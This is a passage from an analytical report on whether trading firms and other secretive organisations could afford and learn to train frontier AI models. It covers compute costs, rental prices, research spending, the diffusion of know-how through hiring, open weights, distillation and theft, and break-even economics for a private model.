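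Most of what the developers publish, however, concerns models they are about to sell. Kwon and Casper point out that release also brings scrutiny the company doesn't control, because users report problems, researchers run their own tests and journalists write about the results. An internal model gets no such scrutiny unless the company discloses something, an employee talks or an accident happens. All three happened at Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026, which is why so much is known about their unreleased models.

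This makes it hard to establish that the leading developers hold *most* of the hidden capability, because it requires comparing them with organisations that disclose far less. Reporters also cover AI companies more closely than they cover trading firms, and can't easily enter a classified laboratory. But the developers have the chips and the staff, have already trained a series of frontier models, and have demonstrated results that their public models had not matched. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of a general-purpose model at a trading firm, a defence contractor or an intelligence agency.

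## Whether a trading firm could afford a frontier training run

Whether anyone outside the leading developers can pay for a frontier training run is partly a matter of arithmetic, because the size of a run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is a chip's average speed over the run as a share of its peak speed. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

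### From chips to a training run

XTX Markets reports having 25,000 chips. If a firm had that many H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and ran them at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it would perform 25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table repeats this calculation for larger numbers of chips and gives the cost of each run at $3 per chip-hour.

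| H100-class chips | Compute in 100 days | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 60 million | $180 million |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 240 million | $720 million |
| 290,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 696 million | $2.1 billion |

A utilisation of 40 per cent is optimistic for a newcomer. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, which would give only 1.3 to 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP from 100,000 chips. But training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would nearly double the peak speed.

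Even the 25,000-chip run is large by the standards of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4o, released that year. The 25,000 chips could do the main training stage of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about twelve days. But XTX bought its chips to predict prices, and it would have to stop that work during the run.

The 100,000-chip run is close in size to the frontier runs of early and mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, almost the same as the 240 million in the table, and cost $490 million. The cost estimate is the same whether xAI rented the chips at about $2 an hour or owned them and paid for wear and electricity. These figures are rough because they rest on vague public statements by xAI. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that many hours, its chips averaged more than half of their 16-bit peak, which would be unusually high. Epoch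 AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

The only compute figures for the leading developers' 2026 models are informal outside estimates, which put the largest models released that spring at around 10^27 FLOP, three times the 100,000-chip run. If training compute had instead grown fivefold in the year after Grok 4, in line with the longer trend, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July.

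According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5 because it was getting more from post-training. But its total spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A trading firm that matched the leaders' final runs could therefore still be far behind them in experiments.

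### What chips cost in late 2026

The assumed price of $3 an hour is about right for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price at $2.74 in an index of actual rentals and the median advertised price at $3.53. The 100,000-chip run would cost about $660 million at the lower price and $850 million at the higher.

Newer chips are no cheaper to rent for the same amount of computation. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports an index price of $9.52 an hour in late November for the B200, a chip of the same generation as the GB200. A B200 does roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as an H100, so this comes to about $4 per H100-equivalent hour.

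A buyer may also struggle to find so many chips at the market price. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush for GPUs at cloud companies and a 40 per cent rise in H100 rental prices. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for a very large block of SpaceX's Colossus chips, and Epoch AI suggests that this may include a large premium. The price would be as low as $3 an hour per H100-equivalent only if Anthropic were getting about 570,000 of them, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 1.

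That deal also lets either side end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. A newcomer that rented chips on those terms could lose them before it finished a 100-day run.

### What the Crusoe contract would buy

Jane Street's reported contract with Crusoe averages $2.6 billion a year. Renting one H100 for a year at $3 an hour costs $26,280, so the contract would pay for about 99,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. It would pay for about 74,000 at $4 an hour, or 148,000 at $2, a rate a customer might get by committing for five years. The actual number depends on the undisclosed chip type and delivery dates.

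With 99,000 H100-equivalents, Jane Street could do the 100,000-chip run in the table about three times a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy all the chips for nearly ten months. Jane Street could not use any of them to predict prices during that time, and by the end the leaders would probably have moved on to newer models. If its $6 billion contract with CoreWeave also covers five years, the two contracts together would pay for about 145,000 H100-equivalents at $3 an hour.

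The contract also leaves Crusoe to raise the money for the hardware. Bloomberg reported that Crusoe was seeking a loan to buy chips, backed by its contracts with Jane Street. The Next Web points out that the agreement was serving as collateral before the public knew it existed. Nesov estimates that a frontier training system costs $35–45 billion to build. A trading firm with good credit can instead pay a cloud company by the year and let it borrow against the contract, much as Anthropic's suppliers do. The trading firm does not need customers for its models, because lenders can rely on its trading profits.

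OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about 19 times the yearly value of Jane Street's contract with Crusoe. At $3 per H100-hour, that would rent 1.9 million H100-equivalents for the year. The ratio overstates the gap in research spending because OpenAI's total includes inference. If inference takes half the money, as it did in 2025, the ratio falls to about ten.

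In 2024, when OpenAI was smaller, it spent $5 billion on compute for research and development. That would have bought about 2.5 billion H100-hours at the usual price of around $2 an hour. The Crusoe contract buys 0.87 billion a year at $3 an hour, so Jane Street would have about a third of OpenAI's 2024 research compute if it used the whole contract for research.

### The costs that a final run leaves out

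The prices in the table are for a run that succeeds the first time and keeps utilisation at 40 per cent. Reinforcement learning is much less efficient, because chips work at a lower share of their peak when they generate text. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage in their main text, and a lower one in an appendix.

A fairly small amount of reinforcement learning can therefore be expensive. If it takes a fifth as much computation as the 100,000-chip run and utilisation is 10 per cent, it needs 192 million chip-hours, which adds about $580 million to the original $720 million.

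Experiments usually cost more than the final run. Developers test ideas on small models, then on larger ones. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while engineers look for the fault. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted by Transformer that developers run so many experiments because they want to be sure their method is right before they commit to a long and costly run.

Training one model might account for between 10 per cent of a firm's spending on research compute, as at OpenAI, and 23 per cent, as at MiniMax. At those shares, a trading firm that trained a model for $720 million would spend between $3.2 billion and $7.5 billion on research compute in total. It would take between one and three years to get that much compute under the Crusoe contract. Salaries and purchased data would cost extra.

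These shares may be a poor guide to a firm that trains only one model. It would not need OpenAI's range of products, and it could copy whatever the leaders had already shown to work. But a team that had never trained a large language model would probably make mistakes that OpenAI no longer makes.

### Why costs fall while the leaders pull away

A firm that can't afford to train a frontier model today might be able to afford an equally capable one later, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a model to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

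Their model of this process has two steps. A developer spends i dollars on training, and the price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, f_h(i). The quality of the algorithms then determines how well the resulting model performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, as chips get cheaper and methods get better. The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance therefore falls, so more organisations can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any fixed sum of money also buys better performance than before, and this performance effect benefits the largest spenders too. They reach new capabilities first, and have moved further ahead by the time a smaller firm can afford the same capabilities.

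An example shows how strong each effect might be. Suppose a trading firm spends $720 million on its largest run every year, while a leading developer starts at $2.5 billion, enough for slightly more than 10^27 FLOP at $3 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite research which found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement a year. If algorithms for language models improved at the same rate and everyone had the same methods, each dollar would buy 3.75 times as much every year. The table shows what each developer gets, with the trading firm's first run set at 1.

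| Developer | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm, always $720 million | 1 | 3.75 | 14 |
| Leader, always $2.5 billion | 3.5 | 13 | 49 |
| Leader, spending 3.5 times as much each year | 3.5 | 46 | 603 |

The first row shows the access effect. After one year the trading firm passes 3.5, the level of today's frontier, without spending more. If the leader's budget also stays the same, the performance effect keeps the leader 3.5 times ahead.

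Pilz and colleagues note that in practice the largest developers also keep raising their spending. The last row assumes that this spending grows 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds frontier training costs have done. The leader's advantage then grows from 3.5-fold to 12-fold after one year and 43-fold after two. If the leader had been growing at this rate all along, the trading firm would be about six months behind at the start, a year behind after one year and nearly a year and a half behind after two. At the present pace of AI progress, those delays correspond to roughly 7, 14 and 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

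To stay six months behind, the trading firm would have to raise its spending just as fast. Its largest run would cost $2.5 billion after one year, $8.8 billion after two and $31 billion after three. For comparison, Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 was $39.6 billion.

The example is more favourable to a firm that rents chips than conditions in 2026 have been. Chips have become better value to buy, but the price of renting an H100 rose from about $2 an hour in 2024 to $2.74 in October 2026. For now, only better algorithms make training cheaper for a firm that rents, and it may not learn about the best ones.

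### When the gap would stop growing

The leaders' advantage would shrink if performance reached a ceiling, because everyone else would catch up as costs fell. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s. Some of a trading firm's work, such as sorting documents by relevance, may have a similar ceiling. But the best scores on the Epoch index have kept rising steadily, so general capability shows no sign of levelling off.

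Diminishing returns would have a similar but weaker effect, because a large lead in compute would then bring only a small lead in performance. This may not help a trading firm much. Traders competing for the same profit need to outperform each other, and Pilz and colleagues argue that even a marginal advantage can bring outsized rewards. They cite speed in computerised trading, where a tiny lead lets one firm take an opportunity first. A model nearly as good as the best could be almost as useful for writing code but much less useful for beating a rival that has the best one.

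The gap would also stop growing if the leaders could no longer raise their spending so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer, because at some point a developer does better to wait and start with improved chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that overall growth could slow after 2027 if run times stop increasing. Developers could make up for this by using more chips. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 2.5 times as many as today's largest site.

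If the leader in the example stopped at $2.5 billion, the trading firm could match it by spending $1.8 billion more on one run. If the slowdown came later, the firm would have to spend more to match the leader.

### What the money permits

Jane Street could easily pay for a training run at the mid-2025 frontier. The run would cost $720 million, less than 2 per cent of the firm's 2025 trading revenue, and even the full research bill of $3.2 billion to $7.5 billion would be 8 to 19 per cent. These costs would be a larger share of profit, since revenue is counted before pay and other expenses. Firms with less money could afford a run at the 2024 frontier, and XTX may already own enough chips for one.

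Jane Street could also afford to train a model at the present frontier, but not for long. One $2.5 billion run would cost about 6 per cent of its trading revenue. If it also spent on research in the same proportion as MiniMax or OpenAI, the total would be $11 billion to $26 billion, or 28 to 66 per cent of that revenue. If frontier costs then kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the total would exceed the firm's 2025 trading revenue within about a year.

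Much of the difference between the low and high figures is the cost of experiments. The more of the leaders' knowledge a firm can get, the fewer experiments it needs to run, so what it can afford depends partly on its access to that knowledge.

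## How training know-how spreads when it is not published

In 2020 a newcomer could have found many of the leading developers' methods in their papers. The developers now leave most of their methods out, so a newcomer has to learn from people who change jobs, from models it can download or query, from shared suppliers, or by theft.

### The decline in publication

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, and xAI tied for last with 14. Developers were especially secretive about training data and training compute, which a newcomer would very much want to know. Even AI21 Labs, one of the three most open companies, withheld its training compute, which it had disclosed a year earlier.

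Some of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators, added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and had to look for the information themselves when a company sent no report. Among developers scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, but Google lost only 6 and Anthropic 5.

### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. Two years later, Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traced how other organisations came to have similar models. It covered nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were at least about as good as GPT-3 and similar in design, and the other two were weaker but interesting for other reasons. Cottier estimated each model's compute, cost and team size, and looked for what had helped or hindered its developer. About 30 experts contributed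 through interviews or emails.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was released. The first openly offered model about as good as GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which took 23 months. It was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them.

The main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, or about $49 million and $6 million including failed attempts and experiments. Meta paid less partly because it had newer chips and partly because others had by then published useful methods and software.

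Money could also make up for inexperience. Cottier estimated that at most three to seven AI laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3 with $2 million for compute, because the team would have had to get nearly everything right and have cheap access to chips. With $10 million, an organisation could have done it with about four people who had two years' experience between them. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that a rich newcomer can afford to make mistakes and learn from them.

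Google and DeepMind had the chips, data and engineers to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Cottier thinks they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably it would improve with scale. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, it might have taken another six months for anyone else to find this out, with a range of one to 18 months. News that something works can therefore help a well-equipped rival as much as instructions for doing it.

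Cottier counted only publicly known models, so the study can't show whether a secretive organisation also copied GPT-3. It does report that DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish a paper on it until December 2021. Until then, the public did not know that anyone had surpassed GPT-3. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published about nine months sooner, and thinks it waited partly to delay wide access to such a powerful model.

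The developers of all these models published their network designs, their training processes and the settings they used. Cottier estimated that a full list of settings saved a developer copying a model about 8 per cent of its compute costs, and gave a 70 per cent chance that the top developers would publish less in future, which they now do. The price of a frontier training run has changed even more, from $12 million to billions of dollars. But newcomers now know that large language models are useful, and they can download models only months behind the best.

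### People who change jobs

Researchers who leave a developer know which experiments failed, how to tell when a training run is going wrong, and which small tests predict how a large model will behave. Papers rarely included much of this, even when developers published freely.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI at the frontier. In 2024 OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Its founders said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which makes it unusually similar to the secretive organisations considered here. The founders who left OpenAI could take their knowledge with them, but they had to get computing power elsewhere.

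Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up for the shortfall in other ways. It could hire researchers from the leaders, but researchers also move the other way, and the leaders usually pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

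Trading firms are an exception because they can match or exceed the leading AI developers' pay. They have already hired scientists from Google DeepMind, but outsiders don't know whether those scientists work on price prediction or on something more general.

Know-how may also enter a trading firm more easily than it leaves. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trading firms in New York and London often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months. Trade-secret law applies in all these places, but it is much more effective at stopping people from taking files than at stopping them from using their experience.

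A few hires may not bring enough know-how to train a frontier model, because frontier developers divide the work among many specialists. Someone who knows how to prepare training data may know little about reinforcement learning or about keeping 100,000 chips in use.

### Open-weight models

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can see the network's design in the files and train the model further, as Bridgewater did with Qwen. Some developers also explain their methods. DeepSeek, which began inside a hedge fund, has published techniques that any other developer can use, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation.

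Open-weight developers seldom explain their data, so a newcomer can use their models without being able to make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analysed 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Wan and colleagues gave three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, an average of only 30 points for transparency.

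How much an organisation gains from using open-weight models depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open-weight model's score on an index of several tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

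Other organisations have made similar comparisons. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, and Mozilla looked at how long a task each model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, focuses on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

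| What the comparison measures | When | Lag behind public closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity than in general ability, and it isn't clear whether the lag is growing. AISI found that the cybersecurity lag had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. A measurement from a single date can be misleading, because the lag shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro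 was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no better open-weight model had appeared.

Good test scores are also a better sign of practical usefulness than they used to be. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

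A secretive organisation can therefore start three or four months behind the public frontier without training anything. These figures leave out the leading developers' internal models. If a developer held its best model for six months before release, an open-weight model that matched it three months after release would arrive nine months after the developer first had that capability.

### Distillation

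A developer can distil a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Its model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, but the developer does not learn how the stronger model was trained.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, the student scored 94 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97. On a test of difficult science questions, it scored 62 per cent, against R1's 72. A student with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84 per cent in mathematics, but only 34 per cent in science. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this and similar evidence that distillation can let a developer reach roughly the same overall level of ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The student still needs its own reinforcement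 learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which models each company had used:

| Company | Alleged targets | Alleged period or amount |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Since late 2024 |
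| Moonshot | Claude, GPT | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens by mid-2026 |

They accused MiniMax of extracting written reasoning and data for reinforcement learning, and StepFun of taking reasoning and programming abilities. The companies allegedly hid their requests by opening fraudulent accounts and sending traffic through intermediaries that removed identifying details. In some prompts, they asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because developers usually hide that reasoning from customers.

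The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also pointed out that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the cost of data it acquired through distillation. A developer that tried to train a similar model without distillation might have to spend much more.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. The agencies wrote of the Chinese government only that it was likely to have been aware of the campaigns.

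Evidence from China also suggests that distilling American models is common. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

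People disagree more about how much distillation has helped. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving fits the second account better, since Chinese developers would still have needed good methods of their own.

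A trading firm could do the same thing at little cost. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $2.5 million at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. A large firm that already uses Claude or GPT heavily for programming might not attract attention. Because the firm would never release its model, outsiders could not examine it for signs that it was trained on another model's output.

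The US agencies also advised developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so a firm could train on spoiled data without knowing it. Outsiders also cannot distil a model that its developer keeps internal. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that models built by distillation may not keep their abilities as developers get better at blocking it.

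### Suppliers and theft

Trading firms and frontier developers buy from many of the same companies. CoreWeave rents chips to OpenAI, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, and its engineers learn things from keeping one customer's large clusters running that help them serve the others. Nvidia gives away software for spreading a training run across many chips because this helps it sell chips. Cottier ranked free tools of this kind among the three factors that most sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models.

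Some suppliers sell expertise directly. The hedge fund Bridgewater trained its document-sorting model through Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded in 2025. Bridgewater could thus use the skills of people who had worked at a frontier developer without hiring them. Suppliers must keep each customer's secrets, so this route probably spreads general engineering practice more readily than a rival's latest discovery.

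Thieves can also steal a supplier's secrets. Stolen weights give them a finished model, and stolen code and documents can help them train the next one too. According to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of the GPT-3 study because they did not seem to have played a part by 2022, but the public learns only of thefts that are detected and reported. Intelligence agencies are the secretive organisations best equipped for such theft, since it is already part of their work. A trading firm that stole secrets would risk prosecution and the loss of its business.

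### How much the secret methods are worth

If the leaders' unpublished methods matter little, a newcomer can simply buy enough chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They calculated training compute from each model's size and the amount of its training data, and fitted this formula:

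ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, corrected for guessing. It rises by 0.79 when compute grows tenfold. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", captures what one company's models have in common, which can include better data, better engineering or help from a stronger teacher model. The remainder is specific to a single model.

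Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the power of the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute. The period term for the newest models was 0.69, which gives about 7.5. A developer in late 2024 therefore needed about 7.5 times less compute than one in early 2023 to reach the same score, because of progress that all developers shared.

Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft was estimated to be 60.5 times as efficient as the small developers in the data, and the greatest difference was 61-fold. These very high figures come mainly from companies that are good at making small models. DeepSeek, despite its reputation for efficiency, was only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers. The regression implies an advantage of about 6-fold for Google, 9-fold for Anthropic and 10-fold for OpenAI, but the last two estimates are so uncertain that Anthropic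 and OpenAI may have no advantage.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute. Llama 2, the best model in the earliest part of their data, scored 30 per cent, and GPT-4.5, the best in the latest part, scored 85 per cent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own methods 0.3, but GPT-4.5 fell 1.3 short of what these three factors predicted.

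This result depends heavily on an outside guess at GPT-4.5's training compute. The study uses about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 13 times Nesov's estimate and over 60 times Epoch AI's. If the rest of the formula stayed the same, compute would account for about 80 per cent of the improvement with Nesov's figure and about 60 per cent with Epoch AI's. GPT-4.5 would then no longer look strangely inefficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the guessed figures and still found that compute mattered most, but leaving those figures out also removed the large closed models that a newcomer would be trying to match.

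The data also stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had data on, frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute.

### What a newcomer with money would lack

If a trading firm is no more efficient than the small developers in the study, and OpenAI's advantage is tenfold, the firm's $720 million training run would produce a model that OpenAI could train for $72 million. On the MMLU-Pro test, a tenfold handicap would lower a score from 85 per cent to about 71 per cent. The firm could close the gap by buying ten times as much compute, but one run would then cost $7.2 billion.

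This is probably too pessimistic. A firm that hired experienced people and copied the published methods of DeepSeek or Moonshot would start well above the level of a typical small developer. It would also benefit from progress shared across the field. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress and private methods contributed about equally when developers made small models more efficient. A firm that only wants a fairly capable model can therefore make much of the progress it needs with public knowledge, but it would need much less compute if it also had the leaders' private methods.

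Even the right methods don't guarantee a good result. After allowing for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this difference is deliberate, because developers tune certain models for certain tasks, and some probably comes from failed experiments. An experienced developer can use what it learned from a failure to try again, but a newcomer might not know whether it used the wrong method or was unlucky.

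Epoch AI's analysis of a tenfold gap in compute fits Jane Street quite well, since OpenAI's research compute costs roughly ten times the yearly value of Jane Street's contract with Crusoe. As an example of rapid copying, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. It also cites several developers who built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with much less compute.

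But copying takes time even when the copier knows exactly what to do. Epoch AI notes that a new training run might last three months, during which the leaders keep improving. It concludes that distillation and copying would narrow a tenfold gap but probably not close it, unless the smaller developer also made a breakthrough.

### Taking without giving back

Epoch AI doubts that copying helps small developers much, because the leaders can copy them in return. Large companies read the academic literature and can apply any good idea from an open-weight model with far more compute. But an organisation that publishes and sells nothing can read every paper and download every open-weight model without giving the leaders anything to study.

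A secretive organisation would therefore keep the whole benefit of its own discoveries while still learning from other people's. This advantage depends on how much it discovers. With a tenth of a leader's compute for experiments, it would probably learn much more from others than from its own work, and it would need an unusually good idea to gain a large private lead over the public frontier.

Secrecy also makes learning harder. Researchers learn a lot by talking to people at other companies, who are less willing to talk to someone who can't share anything in return.

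A secretive organisation would also depend on other companies' willingness to publish. The leading American developers already disclose much less than they did in 2020, and companies that release open weights can stop. Meta's chief executive argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow eventually. Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November without releasing the weights. Amazon, by contrast, became more open with Ergo. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in mid-2026 and decided against it. If companies stopped publishing, the organisation could keep every model it had already downloaded, but it would have to make further improvements itself or hire people who knew how.

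## Whether a private general model would pay for itself

Jane Street could pay for a frontier training run and hire people who know how to do one, but it can also rent a model of about the same quality. Training its own would be a good investment only if the firm earned enough more from it than from a rented model to cover the extra cost.

That cost is high because a private user has nobody to share it with. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent about $9.9 billion on computing, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127% 调整后营业利润24.63亿美元* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that this was $1.72 of revenue for every dollar of computing, up from 68 cents a year earlier. At that quarter's rate of revenue, a customer who spends $100 million a year on Claude supplies about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's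 revenue, yet gets a model that the other customers have helped to pay for.

A trading firm would have to recover the model's whole cost from its trading, because selling access to outsiders, as DeepSeek does, would mean the model was no longer private.

### A break-even calculation

Jane Street earned $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025 and paid its staff $9.38 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). That left $30.2 billion. Suppose that pay always takes the same share of revenue, and that a private model raises revenue by some percentage above what the firm would earn with the best model it could rent. The firm breaks even when:

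required gain = cost of the model ÷ ($30.2 billion × years the advantage lasts)

The table applies this to the cost of matching the present frontier, about $2.5 billion for one final run or $11 billion to $26 billion including research. It also shows a smaller firm, Citadel Securities, assuming that pay takes the same share there. Sen (2026), of Reuters, puts the firm's 2025 trading revenue at about $12.2 billion.

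| What the firm pays for | Cost | Jane Street, one-year advantage | Jane Street, six-month advantage | Citadel Securities, one-year advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final run | $2.5 billion | 8% | 17% | 27% |
| Run and research, in MiniMax's proportion | $11 billion | 36% | 73% | 118% |
| Run and research, in OpenAI's proportion | $26 billion | 86% | 172% | 279% |

The calculation leaves out the rental fees the firm would save, but these are small by comparison. If Jane Street rented models at $50,000 for each of its 3,500 employees, it would pay $175 million a year. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the private model, which would offset some of the saving.

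The 8 per cent figure applies only to a firm that got everything right the first time. With the cost of research included, Jane Street would need at least 36 per cent more revenue for a year, and the next model would cost more. The percentage needed falls as a firm's revenue rises. Jane Street had earned more than $40 billion in 2026 by mid-August, and if it reached $60 billion for the year, every percentage in its columns would fall by a third.

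Jane Street would have no reason to train a less ambitious model, even though it would be cheaper. A run at the mid-2025 frontier costs about $720 million, which the firm could recover with a gain of 2.4 per cent. But the best open-weight models are now only about three months behind the public frontier, so it could download a much better model for free.

Jane Street might also find it hard to tell whether its model was paying for itself. A gain of 36 per cent is about $14 billion a year, and the firm's results swing by more than that for other reasons. It earned $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg, and lost about $15 billion in July 2026. It could compare the two models' forecasts directly, but tests on past data tend to overstate a new method's performance. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, says in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier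 to entry for quant hedge funds* that ideas developed with AI often do far better in historical simulations than in live trading.

### When rivals have the same model

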